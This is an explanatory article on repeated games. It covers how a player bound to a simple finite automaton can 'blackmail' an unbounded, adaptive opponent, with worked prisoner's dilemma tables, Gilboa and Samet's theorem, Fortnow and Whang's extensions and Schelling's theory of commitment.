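# The Tyranny of the Weak: Bounded Against Unbounded Players in Repeated Games

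## Repeated games and players that are simple machines

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times, and each sees what the other did in earlier rounds before choosing again. Game theorists use repeated games to study cooperation, revenge and threats in long-term relationships. The standard theory assumes that every player has a perfect memory and unlimited power to calculate. In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989), Itzhak Gilboa and Dov Samet dropped that assumption for one of two players. The weak player can only follow a small fixed program, while the strong player keeps the standard abilities.

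Gilboa and Samet showed that in some repeated games a weak player, which plays by a program, can do better than a strong one. The strong player's best course is to adapt to whatever program it meets, but adapting to some programs leaves it with the smaller share. Gilboa and Samet call the weak player's tactic "blackmail". The program can be tiny and does no reasoning during the game.

### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

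The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two arrested friends must each decide alone whether to keep quiet (cooperate) or inform on the other (defect). In each cell of the table, the first number goes to the player choosing the row and the second to the player choosing the column.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

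The economist Ariel Rubinstein uses these numbers in *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), as do the computer scientists Fortnow and Whang in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*. The exact values matter little as long as defecting on a cooperator gives the highest payoff, being that cooperator gives the lowest, and both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

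The game that the players repeat is called the stage game. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against a given strategy of the other player, and a dominant strategy is a best response to every strategy the other player may use. In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is dominant because it earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. If both players defect, they get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

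A player's security level is the highest payoff they can guarantee whatever the other player does. In this game it is 1, because a player who cooperates may get 0, while one who defects gets at least 1. Choosing at random does not help here, since any chance of cooperating lowers the guarantee below 1, but it does help in some other games. In matching pennies, one player wins a point from the other if their coins show the same face and loses a point if they differ. A player who always plays heads can lose every round, but one who tosses the coin breaks even on average against any opponent.

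Players in a repeated game need a way to combine their payoffs from many rounds. Gilboa and Samet's result depends on the long-run average payoff, which is the limit of the average over the first *T* rounds as *T* grows. (If the running average never settles down, Fortnow and Whang take the lowest value to which it keeps returning.) No finite stretch of play affects this measure, so a player who earns 0 in each of the first thousand rounds and 3 in every round after that has a long-run average of exactly 3. Economists often prefer discounting, in which each round counts for slightly less than the one before, so a bad start permanently lowers a player's overall payoff. The choice matters a great deal when one player has to spend time finding out how the other behaves, because a finite period of learning doesn't affect the long-run average.

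### A player in four parts

A strategy for a repeated game must specify a move after every possible history of play, and the number of histories grows quickly with the number of rounds. In *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, the game theorist Abraham Neyman considers a prisoner's dilemma with a hundred rounds. The number of strategies available to one player has more decimal digits than there are letters in all the books in the world. Most of these strategies are too complicated for any person or computer to carry out.

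A finite automaton is a way of describing the ones that are not. It has four parts:

- a finite set of states, which are all the memory it has;
- a starting state;
- an action rule, which fixes one action for each state;
- a transition rule, which picks the next state from the current state and the opponent's latest move.

In the first round, the machine takes the action assigned to its starting state. The transition rule then determines the next state from the current state and the opponent's move, the machine takes the action assigned to that state, and the process repeats forever. Renaming the states does not change how the machine plays.

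Two machines come up often. Tit for Tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once, and then defects forever. Each needs two states, here called "nice" and "nasty", and starts in "nice".

| Machine | State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
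| Tit for Tat | nice | cooperate | nice | nasty |
| Tit for Tat | nasty | defect | nice | nasty |
| Grim trigger | nice | cooperate | nice | nasty |
| Grim trigger | nasty | defect | nasty | nasty |

The two differ in a single cell.

Anyone with such a table can work out a best response. Against Tit for Tat, a player who always cooperates averages 3. One who always defects gets 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round, which averages 1 in the long run. Alternating between the two, starting with defection, gives 4, then 0, then 4 again, which averages 2. Every other pattern is a mixture of these, so always cooperating is a best response.

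When both players are finite automata, play eventually cycles, because the two machines have only finitely many pairs of states and play repeats once a pair recurs. The long-run average payoffs therefore always exist. In an example from Rubinstein, the first machine has four states. It cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects for three rounds regardless, then returns to cooperating. The second machine reverses Tit for Tat, cooperating at first and then doing the opposite of the opponent's last move. Over the first five rounds, the first machine earns 3, 0, 1, 4, 4 and the second earns 3, 4, 1, 0, 0. Both then return to their starting states and the same five rounds repeat, so the long-run averages are 2.4 and 1.6.

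Some strategies are easy to describe, but no finite automaton can play them. Rubinstein's example is to cooperate once and defect once, cooperate once and defect twice, cooperate once and defect three times, and so on. This requires counting to ever larger numbers, which a machine with a fixed number of states cannot do.

### Machines with a way back

The cell in which Tit for Tat and grim trigger differ determines whether a mistake can be undone. One cooperative move by the opponent returns Tit for Tat from its nasty state to its nice state, while grim trigger never leaves its nasty state. An automaton is connected if the opponent's moves can lead from any state to any other, perhaps through several states in between, so Tit for Tat is connected and grim trigger is not.

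Gilboa and Samet's theorem covers only connected automata, and a small example shows why. Suppose the strong player knows that it faces either grim trigger or a one-state machine that always cooperates, but not which. The two behave identically until the strong player defects, so it can tell them apart only by defecting. The best response to the machine that always cooperates is to defect in every round, for an average of 4, and the best response to grim trigger is to cooperate for ever, for an average of 3. A strong player that never defects therefore averages 3 instead of 4 against the machine that always cooperates, while one that defects even once can average at most 1 from then on against grim trigger. No strategy is a best response to both machines, so the strong player has no dominant strategy. Fortnow and Whang call strategies such as grim trigger "vengeful" because they can penalise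 a player for ever for something it did early on, before it had any chance to learn.

The difficulty disappears if Tit for Tat replaces grim trigger. The strong player defects once and earns 4. If the opponent defects in the next round, it is Tit for Tat, and the strong player can return it to its nice state by cooperating in that round for a payoff of 0. The strong player earns 4 points over the two rounds, compared with 6 from steady cooperation. This one-time loss of 2 points does not affect the long-run average.

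Connectedness rules out permanent consequences, but a connected machine can still be harsh. Rubinstein's four-state machine is connected because it always returns to cooperation after its three rounds of defection, and it still deters defection. A player who defects against it gets 4 and then at best 1 in each of the next three rounds, or at most 7 points in four rounds, compared with 12 for cooperating throughout. A one-state machine that always defects is also trivially connected, since it has no second state to get stuck in.

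### Running a strategy and choosing one

Economists were uneasy about assuming that players have unlimited computing power long before anyone modelled a player as a machine. In 1955 Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality", called for a theory of choice that fits the computing capacities of real organisms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* recounts. But economists lacked a tractable way to put such a limit into a formal model. Repeated games offered one, because some strategies are intuitively simpler than others, and a strategy's complexity can be measured by the number of states in the smallest automaton that can carry it out. Robert Aumann proposed using automata for this purpose in 1981. According to Ben-Porath's *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1991), Neyman and Rubinstein then independently made the first two studies. Neyman's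 *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) limited the complexity of strategies. Fully rational players defect in every round if the number of rounds is fixed and known, but Neyman showed that even a very high limit on complexity can make cooperation rational. Rubinstein's *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1986) set no limit. Its players care first about their average payoff and, between strategies with equal payoffs, prefer the one with fewer states. Rubinstein called the machines "somewhat artificial", but preferred them to waiting for a satisfactory account of how people actually decide.

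Even a tie-breaker that slight has large effects. Two grim triggers playing each other cooperate forever and never enter their punishment states. Each player could therefore delete that state and earn as much with a smaller machine, but the other player could then defect without being punished. Rubinstein found that permanent mutual cooperation cannot be a solution of the infinitely repeated game on these terms.

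These models account for the difficulty of running a strategy but not the difficulty of choosing one. Rubinstein says so directly, and adds in the later book that a player who must weigh payoff against simplicity faces, if anything, a harder problem than a player in the ordinary repeated game. Ben-Porath suggests interpreting the set-up as people of unlimited ability acting through limited devices, such as computers.

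Finding a best response to a machine can be much harder than carrying it out. A player who knows the machine's table need only choose one good action for each of its states and stick to it, so a best response never needs more states than the machine it answers. Rubinstein proves this for discounted payoffs. Against Tit for Tat, a one-state machine that always cooperates is enough. According to *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (1996), every strategy that an automaton can run has a best response that an automaton can also run, but there may be no automaton that can find it. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, can always find one.

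The words "weak" and "strong" therefore describe the players only during the game. Like a thermostat, a firm whose staff spend a year designing a forty-state pricing program is a weak player once the program goes live.

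## What Gilboa and Samet proved

Gilboa and Samet first circulated their theorem in 1987 as a Tel Aviv University working paper subtitled "the strength of weakness". *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* appeared in a journal two years later with the subtitle changed to "the tyranny of the weak".

In their set-up, the weak player may use a connected finite automaton of any size, and the strong player may use any strategy at all. The strong player knows the stage game and knows that it faces a connected automaton, but it does not know which one, or how many states the automaton has. Gilboa and Samet proved three results:

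- The strong player has a dominant strategy, so a single strategy is a best response to every connected automaton.
- In some games the weak player can exploit this to "blackmail" the strong player, by choosing an automaton whose best response gives the weak player the larger share.
- In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the strong player can push the weak player's long-run average down to its security level. Here the weak player may use any finite automaton, connected or not.

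The existence of a dominant strategy is surprising. Defecting is dominant in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but always defecting is not dominant when the game repeats forever, because it does badly against Tit for Tat. The dominant strategy in the theorem is to work out which machine the opponent is and then play the best response to it. Fortnow and Whang note in their restatement of the theorem that a computer can carry out this procedure. No other strategy, computable or not, does better against any connected automaton.

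### The best response to a known machine

Suppose first that the strong player knows the machine's table. The player's moves then determine the machine's next state, and the player collects a payoff at every step. A simple cycle is a route that returns to its starting state without visiting any other state twice. Tit for Tat has three simple cycles: the strong player can keep it in its nice state, keep it in its nasty state, or move it back and forth between them.

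Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein (1996), in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*, point out that a player facing an automaton need only consider simple cycles. Whenever an endless route through a finite set of states returns to a state, one can cut out the loop it has just completed, so the route breaks up into simple cycles plus a few leftover steps. Its long-run average payoff is therefore a weighted average of the cycles' average payoffs and cannot exceed the highest of them. The strong player should find the simple cycle with the highest average payoff, steer the machine into it and stay there.

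### Finding out which machine it is

The strong player does not know the weak player's table, but it can write down every table the weak player might be using. If each player has two actions, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign actions to *n* states and *n*²ⁿ ways to fill in the transitions. That makes 2 tables with one state, 64 with two, 5,832 with three and 312.5 million with five. Many of them describe the same behaviour, but this does not matter. Because there are finitely many tables of each size, the strong player can list the machines in order of size, leaving out those that are not connected, and the true machine will appear at some finite position on the list.

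The strong player can do badly if it adopts the first machine on the list that fits the history so far, plays the best cycle against it, and moves down the list whenever a prediction turns out wrong. Suppose the weak player uses a suspicious version of Tit for Tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The one-state machines come first on the list. The strong player first guesses that its opponent always cooperates, so it defects, and it sees a defection. It then guesses that the opponent always defects, so it keeps defecting. The opponent copies every defection, so the strong player never sees that its guess is wrong. It earns 1 a round forever, although cooperating once would have led the opponent to cooperate and made 3 a round possible.

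The strong player therefore has to experiment. One procedure that works proceeds in stages, numbered *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In stage *k* the strong player does the following:

1. It collects all the connected machines with up to *k* states that fit the entire history so far.
2. If two of these machines would respond differently to some sequence of moves, it plays that sequence. At least one of the two will make a wrong prediction, and the strong player strikes it out. It repeats this until all the remaining machines would behave identically from then on.
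3. It plays the best cycle against the remaining machines for a very long time, much longer than all the testing so far and all the testing that the next stage could require.

If no machine is left after the second step, the strong player goes straight to the next stage.

Suppose the true machine has seven states. In the first six stages, the strong player may be wrong about the opponent. From stage seven on, the collection always includes the true machine, and no test can eliminate it. When testing ends, every remaining machine behaves as the true one does, so the best cycle against those machines is also the best against the real opponent. Each stage's testing must end because there are finitely many machines to eliminate, and any two machines with up to *k* states that behave differently can be told apart within 2*k* moves.

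The strong player can never be sure it has found the right machine, since a larger one might fit the history equally well, so it never stops testing. But testing takes up a shrinking share of the game. If a stage has 1,000 rounds of tests and a million rounds of the best cycle, the tests lower the average payoff for that stage by at most about 0.004, because every round of the prisoner's dilemma pays between 0 and 4. This loss can be made as small as one likes in later stages, and it is zero in the limit. Play before stage seven doesn't affect the long-run average either, because it lasts only finitely many rounds. However, the number of rounds exploration takes can grow exponentially with the number of states, which matters a great deal to a player with limited time.

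### Connected machines and the grace period

The argument uses connectedness only once the tests are over, when the strong player has to steer the machine from whatever state the tests left it in to the best cycle. If the machine is connected, this takes fewer steps than the machine has states. If it is not, the tests may have made the best cycle permanently unreachable, as a single defection does against grim trigger.

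Fortnow and Whang wanted a result that covers every finite automaton, including vengeful ones, partly because they saw no simple way to tell which strategies are vengeful once the opponent is a more powerful computer. They therefore relaxed the definition of success by giving the strong player a "grace period", a finite number of opening rounds in which to learn about its opponent. A strategy is optimal after *k* rounds against an opponent if it does at least as well as every other strategy that makes the same moves in the first *k* rounds. It is eventually optimal if this holds for some *k*, and eventually dominant if it is eventually optimal against every opponent in the class. The grace period can be longer for some opponents than for others.

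Fortnow and Whang proved that an eventually dominant strategy exists against all finite automata. The strong player first tries to drive the machine into a group of states that are all reachable from one another and that it cannot leave. The machine is then in effect connected, so Gilboa and Samet's argument applies. If the machine was connected from the start, the new definition is equivalent to the old one, because no opening moves can put the best cycle out of reach.

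Under the relaxed definition, a strong player that always defects against grim trigger still counts as eventually optimal, because no other strategy that begins with a defection does any better. The opening defection falls within the grace period, so it doesn't count against the strong player, even though grim trigger defects forever afterward.

Grim trigger also does badly here. A strong player that follows Fortnow and Whang's procedure drives it into its nasty state, which is its only group of states without an exit, and both players then earn 1 a round. A threat of permanent punishment works only if the opponent already knows about it, so a weak player facing an opponent that has to experiment is better off with a machine that forgives.

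The dominant-strategy result also depends on the weak player being a deterministic machine. Fortnow and Whang constructed an automaton for matching pennies that sometimes tosses a coin to choose its next state. A player who shows tails for *k* rounds and heads from then on can expect an average payoff of 1 − 2⁻ᵏ against it, so another round of tails always raises the average. But a player who shows tails forever averages −1, so no strategy is a best response to this automaton. Fortnow and Whang left open whether the result would hold for such machines with a grace period.

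Finite memory matters as well. Fortnow and Whang describe an opponent for the prisoner's dilemma that has time to reread the whole history before each move. It works through a list of all computer programs and checks whether one of them would have made the move that the strong player made at an earlier checkpoint. When it finds a match, it defects for about as many rounds as the game has lasted so far. This lowers the strong player's average to about 2.5 at best, since the strong player got 4 in at most half of the rounds and 1 in the rest. Every strategy that a computer can run is on the list, so it faces these phases again and again. A strategy built to differ from the programs at every checkpoint averages 4 and is a best response, but no computer can run it or any strategy that does nearly as well.

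### Blackmail with five states

If the weak player can count on the strong player to use its dominant strategy, the weak player knows in advance how the strong player will respond to each machine. By choosing a machine, the weak player then in effect chooses the outcome of the whole game.

One example is a machine for the prisoner's dilemma. It starts in a "take" state, in which it defects. It also has a "give" state, in which it cooperates, and three penalty states, in which it defects.

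| State | Action | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| take | defect | give | penalty 1 |
| give | cooperate | take | penalty 1 |
| penalty 1 | defect | penalty 2 | penalty 2 |
| penalty 2 | defect | penalty 3 | penalty 3 |
| penalty 3 | defect | take | take |

As long as the opponent cooperates, the machine alternates between defecting and cooperating. After any defection it defects for three rounds, whatever the opponent does, and then starts again. The machine is connected, since the opponent can always bring it back to "take" and from there to any other state. The strong player has three courses to compare, one for each simple cycle. (It should defect during the penalty rounds, because its moves there have no effect on what the machine does next.)

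| What the strong player does | Its payoffs in one cycle | Its average | The weak player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0, 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Cooperates in "take" and defects in "give" | 0, 4, 1, 1, 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Always defects | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The strong player's best response is to cooperate in every round, including the rounds in which the machine defects. The strong player then averages 1.5 and the weak player averages 3.5, whereas permanent mutual cooperation would give each of them 3. The strong player has tested the machine and knows every entry in the table, but that knowledge gives it no more profitable option.

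With two penalty rounds instead of three, the strong player could cooperate in "take", defect in "give" and collect 0, 4, 1 and 1. That averages 1.5, the same as it gets by complying, so it would have no reason to prefer complying. If it defected, the weak player would also average 1.5.

Mor and colleagues give a general recipe for machines of this type. The machine has a "consensus cycle", a loop of states that yields the desired payoffs, and a "punishment" chain, which the machine enters after any departure from the loop and which eventually leads back to it. The opponent can leave the chain only by cooperating while the machine defects. This lowers the opponent's payoff more than waiting out the penalty would, so the chain can be shorter, and they prove that the smallest machines for a given pair of payoffs punish in this way. Three states are then enough for the example above. After a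 defection, the machine defects until the opponent cooperates once, and then returns to "take". A strong player that defects in "give" gets 0, 4 and 0, an average of 4/3, while one that complies averages 1.5.

Two states are too few. A two-state machine that alternates between defecting and cooperating can respond in only two ways when the strong player defects on its cooperative round. If it stays in its cooperative state, the strong player can earn 4 every round from then on. If it moves to its defecting state, the strong player can alternate between earning 0 and 4, for an average of 2, which is still better than complying. The most a two-state machine can get from the strong player is 3, which is what Tit for Tat gets.

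Two unbounded players can also reach an average of 3.5 for one and 1.5 for the other. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each of which is a best response to the other. By the folk theorem, every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least its security level results from some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. So two unbounded players could settle on 3.5 and 1.5, 1.5 and 3.5, 3 each, or permanent mutual defection. The theory does not determine which of these they reach, whereas in Gilboa and Samet's result the weak player chooses the outcome.

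This conclusion depends on the strong player using its dominant strategy. Mutual defection remains a Nash equilibrium even when one player is an automaton, because always defecting is a best response to an opponent that always defects. A weak player that expects its opponent to always defect therefore gains nothing from using the five-state machine. The argument for blackmail is that a strong player has no reason to always defect, since its dominant strategy does at least as well against every machine and much better against some.

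### How much the weak player can take

The strong player's security level of 1 limits what the weak player can get. If *w* and *s* are the weak and strong players' payoffs in a round, then 3*w* + *s* is at most 12 in every cell of the prisoner's dilemma table. It equals 12 if both players cooperate (9 + 3) or if the weak player defects on a cooperator (12 + 0), and it equals 4 in the other two cells. The same inequality therefore holds for the long-run averages. Since the strong player's average is at least 1, the weak player's average is at most 11/3, or about 3.67.

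The weak player can come as close to 11/3 as it likes. The five-state machine cooperates in half the rounds. A larger machine can cooperate less often, as long as it still cooperates in more than a third of the rounds and punishes defection for longer. One family of such machines has a consensus cycle of 3*m* − 1 rounds, in which the machine defects 2*m* − 1 times and then cooperates *m* times. If the opponent defects, the machine defects for 3*m* rounds and then restarts the cycle. The five-state machine is the case *m* = 1.

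| *m* | States | Strong player's average | Weak player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 11 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 17 | 1.125 | 3.625 |
| 10 | 59 | 1.034 | 3.655 |

In each case the most profitable way to disobey is to cooperate until the last round of the consensus cycle, then defect. With 11 states this gives the strong player 13 points in 11 rounds, an average of 1.18, compared with 1.2 for complying. Only the long-run average counts here, so even a small margin is enough. A machine with *Q* states in this family falls short of 11/3 by 2/(3(*Q* − 1)), so doubling the number of states roughly halves the shortfall. This agrees with a general theorem of Mor and colleagues, in which the error also shrinks in proportion to 1/*Q*.

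The weak player cannot rely on getting exactly 11/3. That would leave the strong player with exactly 1, which it could also get by always defecting, and then the weak player would get only 1 too. So the weak player has to leave the strong player slightly more than 1. Mor and colleagues similarly predict that the owner of an automaton will choose one that gives the opponent the payoff from mutual defection, or slightly more. In other games, the payoffs may be harder to read off a table. Zuo and Tang (2015), in *Optimal Machine Strategies to Commit to in Two-Person Repeated Games*, provide a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem, that calculates the best strategy for the player who commits to a machine.

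The limit on the weak player's average falls if the strong player can leave the game and find another partner, a possibility Mor and colleagues consider. If the strong player expects to average 2 elsewhere, the weak player must let it average at least 2, and by the inequality above can itself average at most 10/3. If a cooperative partner is easy to find and the strong player can expect 3 elsewhere, the weak player's limit is 3 and it can extort nothing. Gilboa and Samet's strong player, however, must play the same opponent forever.

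### Matching pennies and other zero-sum games

Fortnow and Whang trace the difference between the two games to the strong player's best payoff in a single round. In the prisoner's dilemma, that payoff is 4 if the weak player cooperates and 1 if it defects, so the weak player can reward or punish earlier behaviour. In matching pennies, the weak player has no such power. Suppose the strong player wins when the coins match. Its best payoff is one point whether the weak player shows heads or tails, and it gets that point by showing the same face. To do this it only needs to predict the weak player's move, which it can eventually do if the weak player is a deterministic machine.

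The simple procedure that failed against suspicious Tit for Tat works here. The strong player adopts the first machine on its list that fits the history, predicts the next move and matches it. It wins the round if the prediction is right, and otherwise loses the round and strikes out at least one machine. It can therefore lose no more rounds than there are machines ahead of the true one on the list, and it wins all the rest. It may never identify the true machine, because several machines may predict the same moves, but it has no need to experiment, since any machine that keeps predicting correctly lets it keep winning.

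Almost the same argument covers every zero-sum game. Once the strong player's predictions are always right, it knows the weak player's next action before each round and can choose the reply that is worst for the weak player. The weak player then gets at most its security level in any round, which is the highest payoff that a single action can guarantee. The argument doesn't require connectedness, because if a prediction error sends the machine into a group of states it cannot leave, the strong player can still predict it there and hold the weak player to its security level.

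The security level here is the one for a player who cannot randomise. An automaton has a definite action in every state, so it cannot protect itself in matching pennies by tossing a coin. Its security level is −1, and that is what it gets. A bigger machine with a more intricate pattern only postpones this. Gilboa and Samet's strong player has no limit on its size. If it were itself an automaton, it would need to be very much larger than its opponent to gain anything, as Ben-Porath showed for a weak player that picks its machine at random.

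Seeman (2013), in *I'd Rather Stay Stupid*, proved a related result for players who are not automata but whose payoffs are reduced by a penalty for complex strategies. Lowering the penalty can make a player worse off in many games, because a player can believably threaten not to take an action that carries a large penalty, and loses that threat when the penalty falls. Seeman proved that this never happens in two-player games where the payoffs always add up to the same total. The opponent in such a game is already doing as much harm as it can, so a player whose payoffs improve cannot provoke it into doing more.

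The protection holds only for games close to pure conflict. Seeman showed that it still holds if one player has costs that vary with its actions, but can fail if both do. In one example, a player's equilibrium payoff drops from 2.5 to 2 when its own costs disappear. Without them, it always prefers one of its two actions, so the opponent can predict its play and choose the best reply.

### Which weak players gain

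Gilboa and Samet proved only that some weak players do better than strong ones in some games. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, which suits blackmail well, the outcome depends entirely on which machine the weak player uses. The table shows the outcomes when the strong player plays a best response to each of several connected machines.

| The weak player's machine | States | Strong player's average | Weak player's average |
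|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for Tat | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Five-state machine | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Every player in the first column is weak in the theorem's sense, and their average payoffs range from the lowest in the game to nearly the most that any machine can extract. The machine that always cooperates is as rigid as the five-state machine and as easy for the strong player to learn and adapt to, but the best response to it is to exploit it in every round. If the weak player's machine came from habit or chance instead of careful design, the theorem would not rule out the result in the first row.

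## Why a fixed strategy works as a commitment

Rigidity helps a weak player only when it works as a commitment, meaning that the player fixes a strategy in advance and the other player must take it as given. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out this logic in the 1950s, before anyone modelled players as machines.

### Schelling on the power to bind oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The essay became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he later recalled having the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory but not the book itself.

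In one of Schelling's examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. If the buyer announces a limit of $16,000, the seller has little reason to believe it. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 for the house would then cost the buyer $22,000 in total, which is more than it is worth to them. The seller can now take $16,000 or keep the house, so the buyer has gained by making some of their own options worse.

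Schelling concluded that intelligence, wealth and physical strength are not reliable advantages in bargaining and can even be handicaps. A player who makes a commitment leaves the last decision to the other side, but first makes sure that the other side's best choice is the one the player wants. Schelling gave the example of a driver who speeds up until they cannot stop. The other driver has to yield if they realise this.

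### Chicken and the leader payoff

Game theorists call this situation Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each must swerve or go straight.

| | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Go straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If they choose simultaneously, there are two Nash equilibria in which one goes straight and the other swerves, and the game doesn't determine which driver swerves. In a third equilibrium, each goes straight with probability ½, so they crash a quarter of the time and each gets an average payoff of 2.

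The leader payoff is the most a player can earn by committing first while the other player best-responds. In Chicken, a driver who commits to swerving gets 1, because the other then goes straight. If a driver commits to going straight, the other gets 1 for swerving and 0 for crashing, so the other swerves and the leader gets 4. The leader payoff is therefore 4, the highest in the table. Economists also call it the Stackelberg payoff, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 studied a firm that sets its output before its rival does.

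Leading is an advantage in a wide class of games. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* that the payoffs a leader can get in a two-player game are, as a set, at least as high as that player's payoffs from Nash equilibria and correlated equilibria when both players choose at once. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal such as a traffic light tells each player what to do. Most of their conclusions do not hold with three or more players.

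Their leader can commit to a random choice as well as to a definite action. A finite automaton can commit only to definite actions, so leading hurts it in matching pennies.

In one round of the prisoner's dilemma, the leader payoff is 1. The follower's best response to any commitment is to defect, so the leader can do no better than defect too. Commitment helps in the repeated game because a player can commit to a strategy whose moves depend on what the other player did earlier. The leader payoff then rises to 11/3, the limit that blackmail machines approach as they grow.

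### What a useful commitment needs

Schelling argued that a commitment is "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it. A driver who cannot stop gains nothing if the oncoming driver has not noticed. The other side must also adapt to what it learns. Schelling remarked that threats cannot deter an adversary too unintelligent to understand them, so an opponent who adapts well is easier to blackmail than one who cannot adapt.

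The strategy has to make giving in better for the other player than resisting. This takes a threat, which lowers the payoff for resisting, and a reward, which raises the payoff for giving in. In Chicken, going straight provides both, since the other driver gets 0 for resisting and 1 for giving in. No single action in the prisoner's dilemma can do this, because the other player always gains a point by defecting. The committed player therefore needs memory to respond differently to cooperation and defection.

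In the five-state machine, the "give" state is the reward and the three penalty states are the threat. Removing either the reward or the threat eliminates the weak player's advantage, as these best responses show.

| Machine | Strong player's best response | Strong player's average | Weak player's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete five-state machine | Always cooperate | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| No penalties: alternates between defecting and cooperating whatever happens | Always defect | 2.5 | 0.5 |
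| No "give" state: always defects | Always defect | 1 | 1 |

The machine is also easy to learn, since it is connected and its table never changes. The strong player has to do the adapting, and the machine gains nothing against an opponent that always defects.

Carrying out the threat hurts the weak player as well. It gets 1 point in each of the three penalty rounds when it could be averaging 3.5, so it loses 7.5 points with each punishment. A player free to reconsider would be tempted to forgive the defection and resume cooperating at once, and an opponent who expected this would defect. Schelling observed that anyone who threatens mutual harm has no incentive to carry out the threat, but does have an incentive to become bound to carry it out, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. A finite automaton is bound in this way because its table specifies no other move.

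The machine binds its owner less firmly if the commitment can be undone. Schelling pointed out that the seller of the house could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the buyer's bet. Similarly, a firm that makes threats through its pricing program has not committed itself to much if its staff can edit the program overnight. Gilboa and Samet's weak player, however, chooses a machine once and keeps it for the whole game.

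### When the other player sees imperfectly

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower sees can eliminate the advantage a leader gains from commitment.

A game from *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) shows why a fixed strategy works as a commitment. The leader can push or hold, and the follower can yield or stand firm. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's listed first.

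| | Yield | Stand firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Push** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Hold** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If both choose at once, the leader holds, because holding is dominant. The follower then stands firm, and the leader gets 3.20. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader can push. The follower's best response to that is to yield, and the leader gets 4.80.

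Suppose the follower sees a signal that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will push, it must treat a "hold" signal as an error and yield anyway. But if the follower yields regardless of the signal, the leader does better by holding, which gives it 6.40 instead of 4.80. So the leader cannot be certain to push in any equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without randomisation, the leader holds, the follower ignores the signal and stands firm, and the leader gets 3.20, the same as if it had not moved first.

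Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomised strategies. With 1% noise, the game above has another equilibrium in which the leader pushes 99% of the time. The follower always yields after a "push" signal and stands firm about half the time after a "hold" signal. Because the leader sometimes holds, the follower has reason to take a "hold" signal seriously. The leader earns about 4.78 on average, almost the full leader payoff, and still earns 4.60 with 10% noise.

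Van Damme and Hurkens proposed a theory of equilibrium selection that favours the equilibrium close to the leader payoff. But Schlag (2001) reported that almost all of a wide variety of learning and evolutionary processes admit the equilibrium without a first-mover advantage. For games with any number of players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) showed in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that, apart from special cases such as ties in the payoffs, small noise nearly preserves at least one of the outcomes possible without noise.

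Huck and Müller tested this with 120 economics students, who played the game for five rounds with a new opponent each time. A third of them played without noise, a third with 1% noise and a third with 10%. In the noisy versions, the leader hid a written choice in an envelope, and a draw from 100 numbered chips decided whether the signal on the outside was correct. With 1% noise, 13 of the 20 leaders pushed in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number rose from 7 to 14. In an extra session with 10% noise and ten rounds, it rose from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11.

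The leaders profited because the followers were less sophisticated than Bagwell's argument assumes. In the noisy games, followers who saw a "push" signal stood firm in only 16 of 212 cases. They mostly took the signal at face value, and the leaders learned this and pushed more often. The groups were small, but the effect went in the same direction in every noisy session.

*The Fragility of Commitment* makes the same point theoretically. It shows that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a small cost to observe the leader, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the leader's action were invisible. A follower who is certain what the leader will do has no reason to pay to look, and if nobody is watching, the leader has no reason to keep the commitment. Commitment regains its value if the players are only approximately rational.

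Gilboa and Samet's theorem assumes away both problems. The strong player sees every move exactly, and observing the moves doesn't lower its long-run payoff. Adapting to the evidence is therefore a dominant strategy, whatever the strong player expected beforehand. In Bagwell's game, following the signal is not dominant if the signal can be wrong.

### Commitment by reputation

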